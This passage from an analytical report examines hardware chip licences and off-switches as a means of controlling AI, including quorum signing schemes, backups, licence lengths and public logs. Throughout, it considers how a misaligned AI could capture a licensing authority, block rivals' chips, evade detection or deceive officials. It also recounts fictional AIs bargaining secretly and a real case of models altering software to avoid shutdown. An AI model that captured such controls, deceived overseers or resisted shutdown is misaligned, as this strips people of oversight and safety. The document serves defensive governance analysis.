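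Petrie's plan to mix several kinds of security block could increase this danger. If each kind has its own keys, a thief would need all of them to license a chip. But the chip needs every kind of block to work, so if the authority lost the keys to just one kind, the chip might become useless.

Owners could try to break the locks on their own chips, but they would face thousands of circuits designed to withstand well-funded attackers. A future quantum computer might forge licences for some of these circuits, but Petrie wants to include others that could resist it.

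A shutdown would be easier to reverse if firmware enforced the licence. The manufacturer could then replace the public key with an update, if it still had the key it uses to sign updates and the chips could install the update without a current licence.

### Ways to recover

Restoring a backup key would usually be the best way to recover, because it could bring back every locked chip. Staff would need an undamaged backup, signing computers that the intruder did not control, and a way to deliver the licences. An authority that had rehearsed this might recover within days, but it could take weeks if it had to rebuild its systems while an AI was still attacking them. A backup would not help if an approver refused to sign, because the other approvers would not have that approver's key.

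Chips without the control would be available immediately and wouldn't need anyone's permission to run. But most would already be doing other work, and their owners would have to agree to give them up. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever be able to train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers. Defenders could still run existing models on small clusters if they had copies that worked on them.

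If every copy of a key were gone, only new chips could replace the lost capacity. Engineers could reuse most of the design and change the part that contains the public key, but factories would have to replace a fleet that had taken years to build. In an emergency, the first new chips would go to the most urgent uses, so defenders would not have to wait for the whole fleet.

Some proposals for controlling AI would make replacement chips harder to produce. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries might divide the supply chain so that no bloc could make chips alone. They also suggest locking the machines that make guarantee processors, so that producing a different design would require authorisation from an international body. Both measures would make secret production harder, but they would also give an AI with influence over one bloc or that body another way to delay the replacements.

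*Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from the same treaty commentary, discusses a ban on producing new AI chips if governments cannot monitor factories and prevent smuggling. Factories might then switch to other chips or close. If someone destroyed the licensing keys during such a ban, people would have to rely on chips without the control until they could restart production.

### Replacing rivals' hardware by agreement

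In *AI 2027*, AI systems gain control of most of the world's AI hardware by persuading governments to replace the chips, without stealing a key or causing an outage. In both of the story's endings, the United States and China agree to some version of this replacement.

In the ending where the leading American developer slows down to make its AI safer, the decisive negotiations happen in July 2028. The American system, Safer-4, is loyal to the people who run it. China's DeepCent-2 is misaligned and bargains without its government's knowledge. The two AIs agree to design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose highest priority is to enforce their treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. They also agree to design hardware that can run only Consensus-1.

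Both governments accept a public version of the treaty. Chip factories switch to the new design, and each country replaces its old chips in stages, at about the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. This is expected to take several months, and by October the new chips are a significant minority of all chips. The two countries don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to defeat the AI running on its own hardware.

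The other ending, in which the developer does not slow down, has a similar deal in 2029, but both negotiating systems are misaligned. People believe Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it and kills almost everyone in 2030. The two AIs also design its hardware together, but the ending does not specify that the chips can run nothing else.

Existing proposals include a milder version of the treaty chip. Aarne and Petrie describe FlexHEG devices that would refuse any large computation not on an approved list. Governments might want such devices after a major AI incident, and the first ones might go to data centres that only run approved models. If the list contained only one AI, the devices would be much like the hardware in *AI 2027*.

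None of the protections against a lapse in licences would help against such chips, because the chips would be working as intended. There would be no outage to repair or missing key to restore. People who wanted to run a different AI would need old chips or new factories. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre had replaced its chips and was running Consensus-1, but they could not learn from this what goals Consensus-1 had.

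*AI 2027* is fiction, and its timetable depends on superhuman AI directing the factories. A gradual replacement would also give people months to change their minds. By the time of the deal, both governments already rely on AI for military work and diplomacy. A system with that much influence might take over without the special chips, although the chips would make it harder for people to reverse the decision.

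The scenario is also simpler because each country has one dominant AI. In a follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), the leading American company has two strong competitors only a month behind, and Consensus-1 again enforces a treaty. With more AIs involved, more of them would have to agree to a secret bargain, and any of them might do better by exposing it.

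## Whether the switches raise or lower the danger from misaligned AI

An off-switch that a misaligned AI could use against its rivals could also stop the misaligned AI. Some people who propose chip controls want them mainly for that purpose, or to enforce an international pause in AI development. Whether the controls would make people safer depends on how likely each use is and how much difference it would make.

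### Stopping an AI that nobody can find

To shut down an escaped AI, people usually have to find the computers it is running on. Powerful AI systems run on many machines at once, so unplugging one would not stop them, as Axios notes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. If the AI has spread to only a few data centres, the paper says, investigators might trace it through its internet addresses. If many copies are running on home computers or hijacked machines, finding them all might be effectively impossible.

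Operating licences could make part of this search unnecessary. The authority could license only chips whose owners had passed an inspection. If an AI was running on stolen chips in a hidden data centre, those chips would stop when their licences ran out, even if nobody knew where they were. By contrast, someone would have to find the data centre before cutting its power or sending in the police.

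The Center for Data Innovation opposes chip licences but gives an example of what they could do. In the example, Nvidia sells 10,000 GPUs to a company in India, which resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government then refuses to issue more licences, and the GPUs become useless. Refusing licences would also disable chips that a misaligned AI had bought through a front company, once officials discovered who was using them.

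Hardware controls also have an advantage over software ones, because an AI with access to a server may be able to change the software meant to restrain it. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, cites research in which models altered software to avoid a shutdown. Malek used a simulated GPU to look for the parts whose loss would slow it most. Switching off some of its shared memory banks, which hold data the processor cores are working on, was effective, and Malek designed a circuit that can do this while the chip runs. OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, also wants real-time kill switches in AI clusters, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*.

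### Enforcing a pause

Licences could also hold back people who are still building more powerful AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" based partly on offline licensing, which gives each chip a renewable quota of computation. The authority might approve renewals automatically in normal times and refuse them during a pause.

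Al Ramiah and colleagues rate a firmware version as having low resistance to tampering and warn that people might forge licences. They also point out that a developer could get around limits on individual chips by splitting a large training run into many small ones. The authority would notice this only by comparing records from different clusters.

A pause needs international enforcement because countries that stopped alone would soon fall behind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Their draft agreement, also from MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, perhaps for decades, until developers could build superintelligence safely.

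The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

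This agreement could begin without an off-switch in the chips, because inspectors could at first enforce the pause through continuing physical access to them. Once engineers had developed tamper-resistant mechanisms for the chips, owners could use the chips for more purposes with fewer inspections, which would make the pause cheaper and less intrusive.

### An undetected AI would keep its licences

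A dead-man design stops a misaligned AI only if someone decides not to renew its licences. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), any shutdown requires people to identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Licences help people trace the danger to components they can reach, but don't help them identify it in time.

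The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how detection can lag. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If OpenAI's chips had needed daily licences, the licensing authority would have had no reason to withhold them during those four days.

People may also fail to stop a system when they can see the harm. Perez had two language models classify reports of AI harm, and they found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. For AI agents, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop them. For informational, economic and societal harms, people more often lacked the legal authority. The finding about agents supports building better ways to stop them, but many of the incidents were far too small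 to justify shutting down a cluster of chips.

Licensing would also create a target that does not exist today, a worldwide authority that could stop most of the world's AI chips by withholding its permission. If the AI captured that authority before officials noticed the danger, they would be unable to stop the AI's chips and might lose the ones they needed to fight it.

### A break-even calculation

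A simple model can compare the protection with the danger. Nobody has measured the chances it uses, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that a misaligned AI is trying to gain power that people could not take back, and let:

- q be its chance of success without the chip controls;
- s be the fraction of that chance that a working, uncaptured switch removes;
- c be the chance that the AI captures the switch; and
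- v be the amount that capture adds to its chance of success.

If the AI fails to capture the switch, its chance of success falls by qs. If it captures the switch, its chance rises by v. The controls therefore reduce the overall risk when

(1 − c)qs > cv

The two sides are equal when c = qs/(qs + v). Installing the switch makes people safer if the chance of capture is below this value, and less safe if it is above.

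Suppose the AI would succeed half the time without the controls (q = 0.5), an uncaptured switch removes 30% of that chance (s = 0.3), and capture adds 20 percentage points to it (v = 0.2). The break-even probability of capture is then 0.15/0.35, or 0.43, so the controls are worth having even if the AI has a 40% chance of capturing them. If the switch removes only 10% of the AI's chance of success, the break-even falls to 0.05/0.25, or 0.20.

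The table shows the AI's overall chance of success in both cases. Without the controls it would be 50%.

| Chance that the AI captures the switch | Uncaptured switch removes 30% | Uncaptured switch removes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 45% |
| 10% | 38.5% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 42% | 50% |
| 40% | 49% | 55% |
| 60% | 56% | 60% |

The chance of capture and the usefulness of the switch are probably linked. A more capable AI would probably be better at breaking into the authority or deceiving its staff, which raises c. It would also be better at avoiding detection and finding chips without the control, which lowers s. The switch would make an AI in the 10% row and the 30% column 11.5 points less likely to succeed. A more capable AI might be in the 40% row and the 10% column, where the same switch makes success 5 points more likely.

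This matters because the controls would take years to put in place. On the timetable Ansari cites, a programme that began now would face the AI systems of the early 2030s. Current models can already take over a simulated company network with ordinary defences.

The table keeps q at 50%, but a more capable AI would probably also do better without the controls. At the extreme, an AI with a 95% chance of success could gain at most another 5 percentage points from capturing the switch. Installing the switch would then do little harm and probably little good.

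Chips without the control lower both s and v, but not necessarily by the same amount. A misaligned AI could look for such chips to run on, while its rivals would mostly have to use the chips they had already bought. If only some chips carried the control, the AI might escape the switch more easily than its rivals could.

### Whether the AI could disable its rivals anyway

Supporters of the controls can reply that an AI able to capture a well-guarded licensing authority could also stop its rivals in other ways, such as erasing the software on their servers or attacking their electricity supply. Since q already includes those attacks, capturing the switch would add less. If v were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the break-even would rise from 0.43 to 0.75 when s is 0.3, and from 0.20 to 0.50 when s is 0.1.

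The reply is partly right. A few companies own much of the world's AI computing power, so an AI might not have to break into many networks to do serious damage. But the victims could often recover by wiping their machines and reinstalling the software, and the AI would have to keep disrupting each company separately. Owners cannot easily restart chips whose licences have expired. Capturing the switches would therefore help the AI most if it needed its rivals to stay offline for a long time.

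The reply also fails for an AI that officials had put in charge of renewals, because that AI might be unable to break into a rival's data centre.

### Cutting the power or the cloud access

Another reply is that people can already shut down an AI without modifying its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, describes disconnecting a data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Outsiders could confirm the shutdown by measuring the site's electricity use, or possibly with thermal imaging. Other important computing in the building would stop too, so the report recommends housing it elsewhere. Operators could instead unplug only the AI chips, with cameras or inspectors to verify this.

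Barnett and colleagues consider controls at data centres technologically ready, unlike hardware-enabled mechanisms. Cutting the power also gives an AI less to capture, because it would need to take over each site's electrical controls, and workers at many sites could still disconnect equipment by hand.

Governments can also order a developer to withdraw a model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Perez explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It did not restore Fable 5 worldwide until 1 July.

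The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would give the government clearer powers of this kind. Large developers would have to keep the ability to restrict their models, reduce the models' computing power or shut them down, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The Homeland Security secretary could order them to do so if, for example, an AI had sabotaged an instruction to shut down. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers. Representative Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, wants Congress to pass the bill before its current session ends. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

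The government would hold no switch of its own, so an AI that wanted to misuse the Act would have to deceive officials into issuing an order. The targeted company would then know who had ordered the shutdown and could restart its own chips if officials withdrew the order.

This approach relies on a company that is able and willing to obey. DW points out that the proposed switch would not stop a product still in testing, like the OpenAI model involved in the July incident. An order to withdraw a model from customers also would not necessarily stop the company from running it internally. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, says the bill could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting its requirements and doing no more. Chip licences could have the same effect if they made developers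 less careful about other safeguards.

Rented computing power is another gap. Ansari warns that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can split its work among several others. Some Chinese AI companies already rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A proposed US law, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. Chip licences would not close this gap on their own, because an AI that rented chips under a false name would be using properly licensed hardware.

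Power cuts and orders to developers therefore work best when the AI is in a known data centre and its owner cooperates. Chip licences add protection when nobody knows where the chips are, or when the owner or its government refuses to shut them down. If the most dangerous AI systems stay in the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, s could be closer to 0.1 than 0.3.

Neither approach deals well with an AI that has spread across personal computers. Barnett and colleagues suggest researching last resorts, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid or using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. A licence would do far less damage, but governments would probably exempt the graphics cards in home computers from needing one.

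### What chip makers can already do

Another reply is that licences would add little danger because chip makers can already change how their chips behave by signing new firmware. An AI that captured the update process could do much of what it could do by controlling the licences. The model's q already includes this danger, so v should include only the danger that licensing adds.

However, owners can currently postpone or refuse an update, and their chips keep working. A chip that needs licences will stop even if its owner does nothing, so owners could no longer protect themselves by waiting. A separate licensing authority would also give the AI a second organisation to attack, and capturing either one might be enough to stop its rivals.

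The existing power is also better suited to attacking honest companies than to stopping criminals. A law-abiding data centre normally installs the manufacturer's updates, but a smuggler can avoid them. A licence already on the chip when the smuggler gets it would be much harder to avoid. So the reply is most convincing for a firmware licence on chips whose owners already install updates promptly, and weaker for locks in a chip's circuits, which an update cannot remove.

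### Foreign buyers and the fear of an American shutdown

The Center for Data Innovation objects to these controls for reasons that have little to do with misaligned AI. In 2024 it argued that they would raise chip makers' costs, make American chips less competitive and increase the price of computing worldwide. It also said that users in the United States and abroad would worry about a shutdown by the US government.

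The Center accuses American policymakers of a double standard. They worry about Chinese-made drones, Chinese control of TikTok, and China remotely disabling cars on American roads or cranes in American ports. The Center expects that even close allies would object if the United States put a similar power into the chips they buy.

Cost is now a weaker objection to tracking than to licensing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that having chips signal their location was the cheapest way to comply with the Chip Security Act, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That finding doesn't cover the cost of running a licensing authority or the losses when one fails. New export sales might offset some of these costs.

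The fear of a shutdown looks more reasonable after the order to Anthropic in June. Kohli (2026) wrote in India, in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, that a model that businesses around the world had built their work on had disappeared overnight. Kohli called this the worst fear of people who study technology and geopolitics.

Foreign customers of American AI companies already face this risk, because the order needed no chip controls. But a foreign company that owns its chips can currently switch to another model and keep working. If the chips needed American licences, it could lose the hardware as well. Supporters of licensing could address this by proposing that the buyer's own government share control of the licences, so that Washington alone could not withhold them.

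The Center also argued that export controls were unlikely to hold China back, because it had a stock of chips and was developing its own supply. If licences drove other buyers towards Chinese chips that lack the control, a misaligned AI would have more places to run that the switch could not reach. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would avoid this problem by making China one of its leaders and tracking new chips wherever they are made, but they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

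The Center is less critical of an alternative called "fixed set", which limits how many chips, or which ones, can communicate with one another. Gaming consoles and small clusters would work normally, but nobody could combine their chips into a supercomputer. A limit built permanently into the hardware would not need regular licences, so there would be none for an AI to withhold. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research by Google DeepMind in which developers trained a large model with about a hundredth of the communication capacity they previously needed. If such methods keep improving, limiting the connections between chips may do little to prevent large training runs.

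## Dividing the authority to license chips

Sharing control of the licences among several governments might reassure foreign buyers, and it would prevent an AI from licensing its own chips by capturing a single office. But if every government has to sign, an AI that captures any one government can stop everybody's chips.

### Counting the captured key-holders

Under a quorum, or k-of-n, rule, a licence is valid once any k of n key-holders have signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the procedure for firmware updates, and a chip could check licences in the same way. The device stores every holder's public key. When an update arrives, the device computes the update's hash and checks the attached signatures, ignoring any from people not on its list and any second signature from the same holder. It accepts the update once it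 has found k valid signatures.

If issuing a licence takes signatures from k of n holders, an AI that captures k holders can issue licences by itself. It can block licences by capturing n − k + 1 holders, because fewer than k are then left to sign. With five holders and a threshold of four, it needs four to issue and only two to block. The two numbers add to n + 1, so raising the threshold makes issuing harder and blocking easier.

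Suppose there are five holders, and the AI has a 10% chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it captures exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, where the 10 is the number of possible groups of three. Adding the chances that it captures four or five gives a 0.86% chance that it captures at least three.

| Signatures required | Chance the AI can issue licences | Chance the AI can block licences | Chance it can do both |
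|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.001% |

An AI with no exempt hardware must license its own chips and block licenses for its rivals' chips. A simple majority is the easiest rule for it to exploit, because controlling the same three holders is enough for both tasks. Any other threshold would require it to control at least four. An AI that already has exempt chips only needs to block its rivals' licenses.

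Blocking licences is probably easier than the table suggests. The AI needs a working key, or control over someone who has one, to issue a licence, but it can block licences by taking key holders offline or destroying their keys. If it had a 20% chance of stopping each holder from using their key, its chance of blocking a 3-of-5 quorum would be 5.8% instead of 0.86%. For a 2-of-5 quorum, it would be 0.67%.

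Letting an AI block its rivals is a worse failure than letting it license itself. If the AI can only license itself, the switch has failed to stop it, but its rivals still have their chips, much as they would without the switch. If it can block its rivals, they are worse off than if there were no switch. This is a reason to set the threshold below a majority, perhaps at two of five.

That conclusion is an inference from the arithmetic, and Petrie's firmware proposal tends towards the opposite view. It suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of them, sign each licence, because one regulator's key might leak. With six regulators and a two-thirds rule, an AI would need four regulators to issue licences and three to block them.

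Different decisions can require different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority to replace the whole system but fewer signatures to change a setting within a fixed range. An update could also change the list of holders, so the other holders could remove a colleague whose key a thief had copied, if they had enough signatures without that colleague's. But an AI that briefly controlled enough holders could use the same power to remove the rest and make its control permanent.

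### One weakness in every office

The table assumes that capturing one holder doesn't make it easier to capture the next. Suppose instead that all five offices keep their keys in the same make of hardware security module, and that there is a 5% chance of the AI finding a flaw that gives it control of every one. Its chance of capturing at least three holders rises from 0.86% to 5.8%:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0086) = 0.058

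Because the holders share a flaw, no threshold can bring the AI's chance of issuing or blocking licenses below 5%, and adding holders hardly helps. With nine holders and a threshold of five, the AI would succeed only 0.09% of the time if it had to capture each holder independently, but the shared flaw would keep its total chance at 5.1%.

Anderson and Fuloria pointed out a weakness of this kind in a possible scheme for electricity meters. Each supplier would have its own key, but a meter would trust that key only because the meter's manufacturer had certified it. An attacker with the manufacturer's key could issue false certificates and so compromise all the suppliers at once. Anderson and Fuloria thought variety might limit the damage. If different makes of meter and different suppliers' software produced 18 separate systems, one error or attack might not affect them all.

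A shared AI assistant could give a misaligned AI the same kind of access to a licensing authority. If five offices used the same model to check applications and summarise them for officials, their five signatures might reflect only one judgement. A model with a hidden loyalty could recommend the same refusal to all five offices, even if each had its own make of security module. This example is an inference from Anderson and Fuloria, who wrote about keys and meters. Offices with different assistants could still be deceived by the same false evidence if none collected its own.

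One remedy would be to limit how many holders rely on the same product. In a 3-of-5 quorum, any three holders can issue or block licences, so no more than two should share a security module, an AI model or a software supplier. The authority would therefore need at least three suppliers for each. In a 2-of-5 quorum, every holder would need different ones, because a flaw shared by two could let the AI issue licences. This variety would cost money but would not reduce the authority's power to stop a dangerous AI. It might be hardest to achieve for AI models, because different companies may train them on similar data, giving them similar weaknesses.

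In the firmware proposal, Petrie suggests that chip makers could save the regulator work by distributing approved licences from their existing servers. The company that signed a chip's firmware would then also deliver the chip's licences, so an intruder at that company might be able to interfere with both.

Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, one supplied by each of two blocs that distrust each other. The device would lock down if the processors gave different outputs, so a backdoor in one could not release the chip from the rules. But either processor could stop the chip by giving a mismatched output, which is also the weakness of a 2-of-2 quorum.

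### Approving new rules and extending old ones

Under the FlexHEG proposals, every approver must sign new rules, but a smaller number can extend the current ones, so one approver's refusal does not lock everyone's chips.

Aarne and Petrie also consider replacing unanimity with k-of-n voting, but warn that a coalition could pass a rule slowing a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. A misaligned AI that controlled k votes could target a rival in the same way. A major state would want enough votes to block new rules by itself. Aarne and Petrie put this at n − k votes, but it takes n − k + 1. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, the other seven votes could still outvote a state with three, so it would need four.

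However, requiring every approver to agree makes it harder to respond to danger. The rules can be only as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept, and each additional approver slows agreement. An AI that had gained control of one approver could veto any rule meant to restrain it.

As with any quorum, requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder to misuse but easier to block. Suppose there are three approvers. If one signature is enough, the chips would lock only if all three refused, but any one of them could secretly extend the old rules. In a scenario Aarne and Petrie describe, the approvers learn of a new risk and all sign stricter rules. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old version and keeps using it in some of its data centres, where the chips cannot detect that newer rules exist. Requiring two signatures would prevent one approver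 from doing this alone, but any two approvers could then lock everyone's chips by refusing to extend.

Aarne and Petrie have states in mind, but a secret extension would also benefit a misaligned AI. It could keep training under rules everyone else had abandoned, or keep exploiting a flaw in the old firmware that the new version fixed.

Even an open extension could preserve such a flaw. If the AI's approver vetoed the repair, the others might extend the old version to keep their chips running. The AI would then remain free of rules that everyone else obeyed, which would put its opponents at a disadvantage for as long as the veto lasted. This is still less harmful than a lockdown, because the opponents would have working chips.

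Attestation would expose some secret extensions, and rollback protection would stop a chip with the new version from returning to the old one. But an approver could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and move them to a hidden data centre, where nobody could request attestation reports from them.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest numbering the signatures. Each approver's signing key would be inside a FlexHEG guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and keep a record. The processor would not sign two versions with conflicting numbers or lifetimes, so an approver that had signed the new rules could not sign a competing extension of the old ones. They leave the details to further research.

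Backup keys would complicate this remedy. According to Petrie and Aarne's technical report, proving that a holder has *not* signed something would probably require evidence from every device that contains the key. If a backup device kept its own count, the holder could use it to sign the extension without the signature appearing in the main device's record. The devices would have to share one count, or the backups would have to stay sealed where the other approvers could inspect them.

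### A licence from any one of several states

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could accept an operating licence from any one of several major states. This would make the chip very hard to disable, because it would stop only if all of them refused. With five states, this is the 1-of-5 rule in the table. An AI would have a one in 100,000 chance of being able to block licences, but a 41% chance of capturing at least one state and licensing its own chips.

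The rule would therefore remove nearly all the danger of a hostile shutdown, but also much of the switch's protective value. A smuggler would need only one sympathetic government to get licences. A major power could keep its own AI project running over the others' objections, so licences could not force it to pause. In the break-even model, the rule would lower both the chance that an AI turns the switch on its rivals and the fraction of the AI's chance of success that the switch removes.

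The switch would still help against an escaped AI if every state wanted to stop it and it had captured none of them. For export controls or a contested pause, a threshold of two or three would be more useful.

Whatever the threshold, the states would have to deliver their licences separately. If every licence passed through one server, an AI could block them all there without capturing any state.

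### One signature for every chip

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes an off-switch for industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time.

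This is a 3-of-3 quorum, so any one of the three bodies could start the pause by not signing. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of capturing each body, it would have a 27% chance of capturing at least one.

That figure overstates the risk because every device would use the same signatures, so nobody could authorise one chip without authorising all the others. An AI that prevented one of the bodies from signing would stop its own chips too, unless they were exempt. It would also struggle to cut off a single rival, since anyone with the week's signatures could pass them on.

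The drawback is that the bodies could only stop everyone or no one, so they could not refuse a licence to a single smuggler or dangerous project. That may be enough for an emergency pause, but it is useless for enforcing export controls. The design would also suit an AI with plenty of exempt hardware, which could stop all its rivals by capturing one body.

### How long a licence should last

If expiry dates are evenly spread, chips with T-day licences will run for an average of T/2 days after renewals stop. This is true whether an AI has cut off an honest owner or officials have cut off a dangerous AI. Either would have 3.5 days on average with a seven-day licence, and 45 days with a 90-day licence.

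Petrie and Aarne point out that the length of a licence also limits how quickly new rules can take effect, because an owner with a three-month licence can ignore an update for three months. But very frequent renewals burden the people who run the chips.

Short licences renewed early would keep more chips running through a brief outage than longer licences renewed at expiry, even if the average delay before chips stopped was the same. Suppose licences last 14 days and owners renew them every seven, so that each chip always has at least a week left. If renewals stopped, the chips would run for another 10.5 days on average. Licences of 21 days, renewed only when they expired, would give the same average. But a week-long outage would stop a third of the chips with 21-day licences and none of the chips with 14-day licences.

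This calculation is an inference, but Petrie's designs seem compatible with it. The firmware version could store several licences, and a security block in the embedded version adds each new licence to its remaining allowance. The authority would have to limit how far ahead owners could renew, or they would stockpile licences, which Petrie wants to prevent. A restart would also erase the reserve in the embedded version.

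Licences that last a few weeks seem a reasonable compromise. They would expire too late to stop an AI that could do great harm within days, but if officials knew where it was running, they could cut its power immediately. Shorter licences would mainly help against chips that nobody can find. The case for accepting the risks of licences that last only days would be stronger if officials expected the most dangerous systems to run on hidden chips.

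Offline delivery makes short licences less risky for honest owners. Under Petrie's firmware proposal, the owner of an isolated cluster could email a list of its chips, or submit it through a web portal, and receive licences for them. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, so that the cluster's own data cannot leak out the same way. A diode would not be enough for the embedded design, whose chips have to send out nonces before they can receive licences.

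Delivering licences offline barely weakens the protection they provide. The chip still checks every signature, so a smuggler who receives files by courier is no closer to getting a valid licence.

### Notice before a refusal

The authority could warn a company before refusing it a license. Anderson and Fuloria proposed this for electricity meters. Before moving a household to prepayment, the meter would notify it and wait perhaps 14 days, so that an attack would become obvious before anybody lost power. They also noted that the commands used to reduce demand during a shortage might take effect without notice, and an attacker could use those instead.

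Applying this idea to AI chips is an inference, and the idea works less well with a dead-man design. A meter can wait before carrying out an order, but a chip that has been refused a licence receives no order to delay. The authority could promise to keep licensing the company for another 14 days, which would give the company time to appeal and the other key-holders time to check the evidence. This would help if an AI had deceived the officials. If the AI had instead stopped the authority from sending licences, only the licensed time already stored on the chip would help.

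Notice would also help a company that really was running a dangerous AI. In 14 days, it might finish a training run or copy its model to chips without the control. The authority would probably want to waive the notice in an emergency, so a misaligned AI would try to make its rival look like an emergency. Requiring four of the five holders to agree to a waiver would make that harder, but would also slow the response to a real emergency.

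### Spreading the keys across batches and backups

The protection offered by Petrie's separate keys for each batch of chips would depend on how the authority assigned chips to batches. If each batch went to one customer, an AI could disable a company's entire fleet by destroying one key. If the authority instead assigned chips at random to ten batches, losing a key would disable about a tenth of every large owner's chips, including those of an AI that depended on licences.

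Using random batches is this report's inference, but Aarne and Petrie propose a similar precaution for a different purpose. They would give each customer a random selection of FlexHEG devices, so that nobody could predictably buy up a batch with planted flaws. Neither measure would weaken the authority's ability to refuse a licence. The main drawbacks would be managing more keys and, after a loss, rearranging training runs around the missing chips. Separate keys would add little security if the authority kept them all in the same kind of device.

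Petrie also recommends distributed backups, and in a 3-of-5 quorum each holder might need only one or two. The quorum can lose two holders' keys and continue to sign, so an AI would have to destroy every copy of three holders' keys to disable the chips permanently. Keeping so few backups would also leave fewer copies for a thief to find. A 5-of-5 quorum has no such margin, because losing one holder's key would stop it from signing.

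The backup key that Anderson and Fuloria suggested for meters might stay in a vault until the energy regulator persuaded a court to release it. To give AI chips a similar backup, manufacturers would have to build the matching public key into them from the start. The backup key could then restore the chips after an attack on the main authority, without weakening the switch in normal times. But if the chips accepted the backup key's signature alone, anyone who stole the key could license any chip without capturing a quorum.

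### Making the signatures public

A public log could reveal licences and extensions that a captor had issued in secret. As an option, *d/acc* suggests that chips could require a zero-knowledge proof that the weekly signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers maintain. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

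The same requirement might be useful for FlexHEG, although *d/acc* does not discuss this. If devices accepted only published extensions, an approver could not secretly extend the old rules for itself. An AI with stolen signing keys could still license its own chips, but investigators could see that it had done so.

Refusals are harder to record than approvals because they produce no signature. The authority could let owners publish their requests so that outsiders could see which ones had gone unanswered. Outsiders could then spot a pattern of delays affecting one AI's competitors, even if that AI wrote the authority's internal reports. But unless the public log concealed the owners' identities, it would also show an attacker who had which chips.

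If chips required proof that a licence had been published in the log, an AI could also stop them by blocking publication. It would be safer to let chips accept licences without this proof and have people check the log afterwards. A stolen key would then work until somebody noticed, but an attack on the log would not stop honest owners' chips.

### Keeping AI out of the signing room

The published designs do not require people to sign licences without AI help. Requiring this would be an obvious precaution against an AI that had taken over the authority's work, but it is practical only when there are few signatures. Petrie's embedded design needs far too many for people to review. Buterin's scheme needs three signatures a week, and a FlexHEG approver might sign one update every three months. Officials could meet in person for each FlexHEG update, check its hash on offline computers, and sign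 it.

Where there are too many licences for people to approve one by one, they could instead approve a list of customers and have simple software, with no AI model in it, sign licences for those customers. This would make it harder for an AI to add its own company to the list or quietly remove a rival. An intruder could still disable the software.

Human-only signing would slow down repairs, since an urgent firmware fix might have to wait for signing ceremonies in several capitals. It would not delay an emergency shutdown, because withholding a licence takes no signature. The signatures would add little protection if officials relied on an AI's summary of a long update, so each key holder would need engineers who could examine the code themselves.

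## Limiting what the mechanism can do, and checking that it does no more

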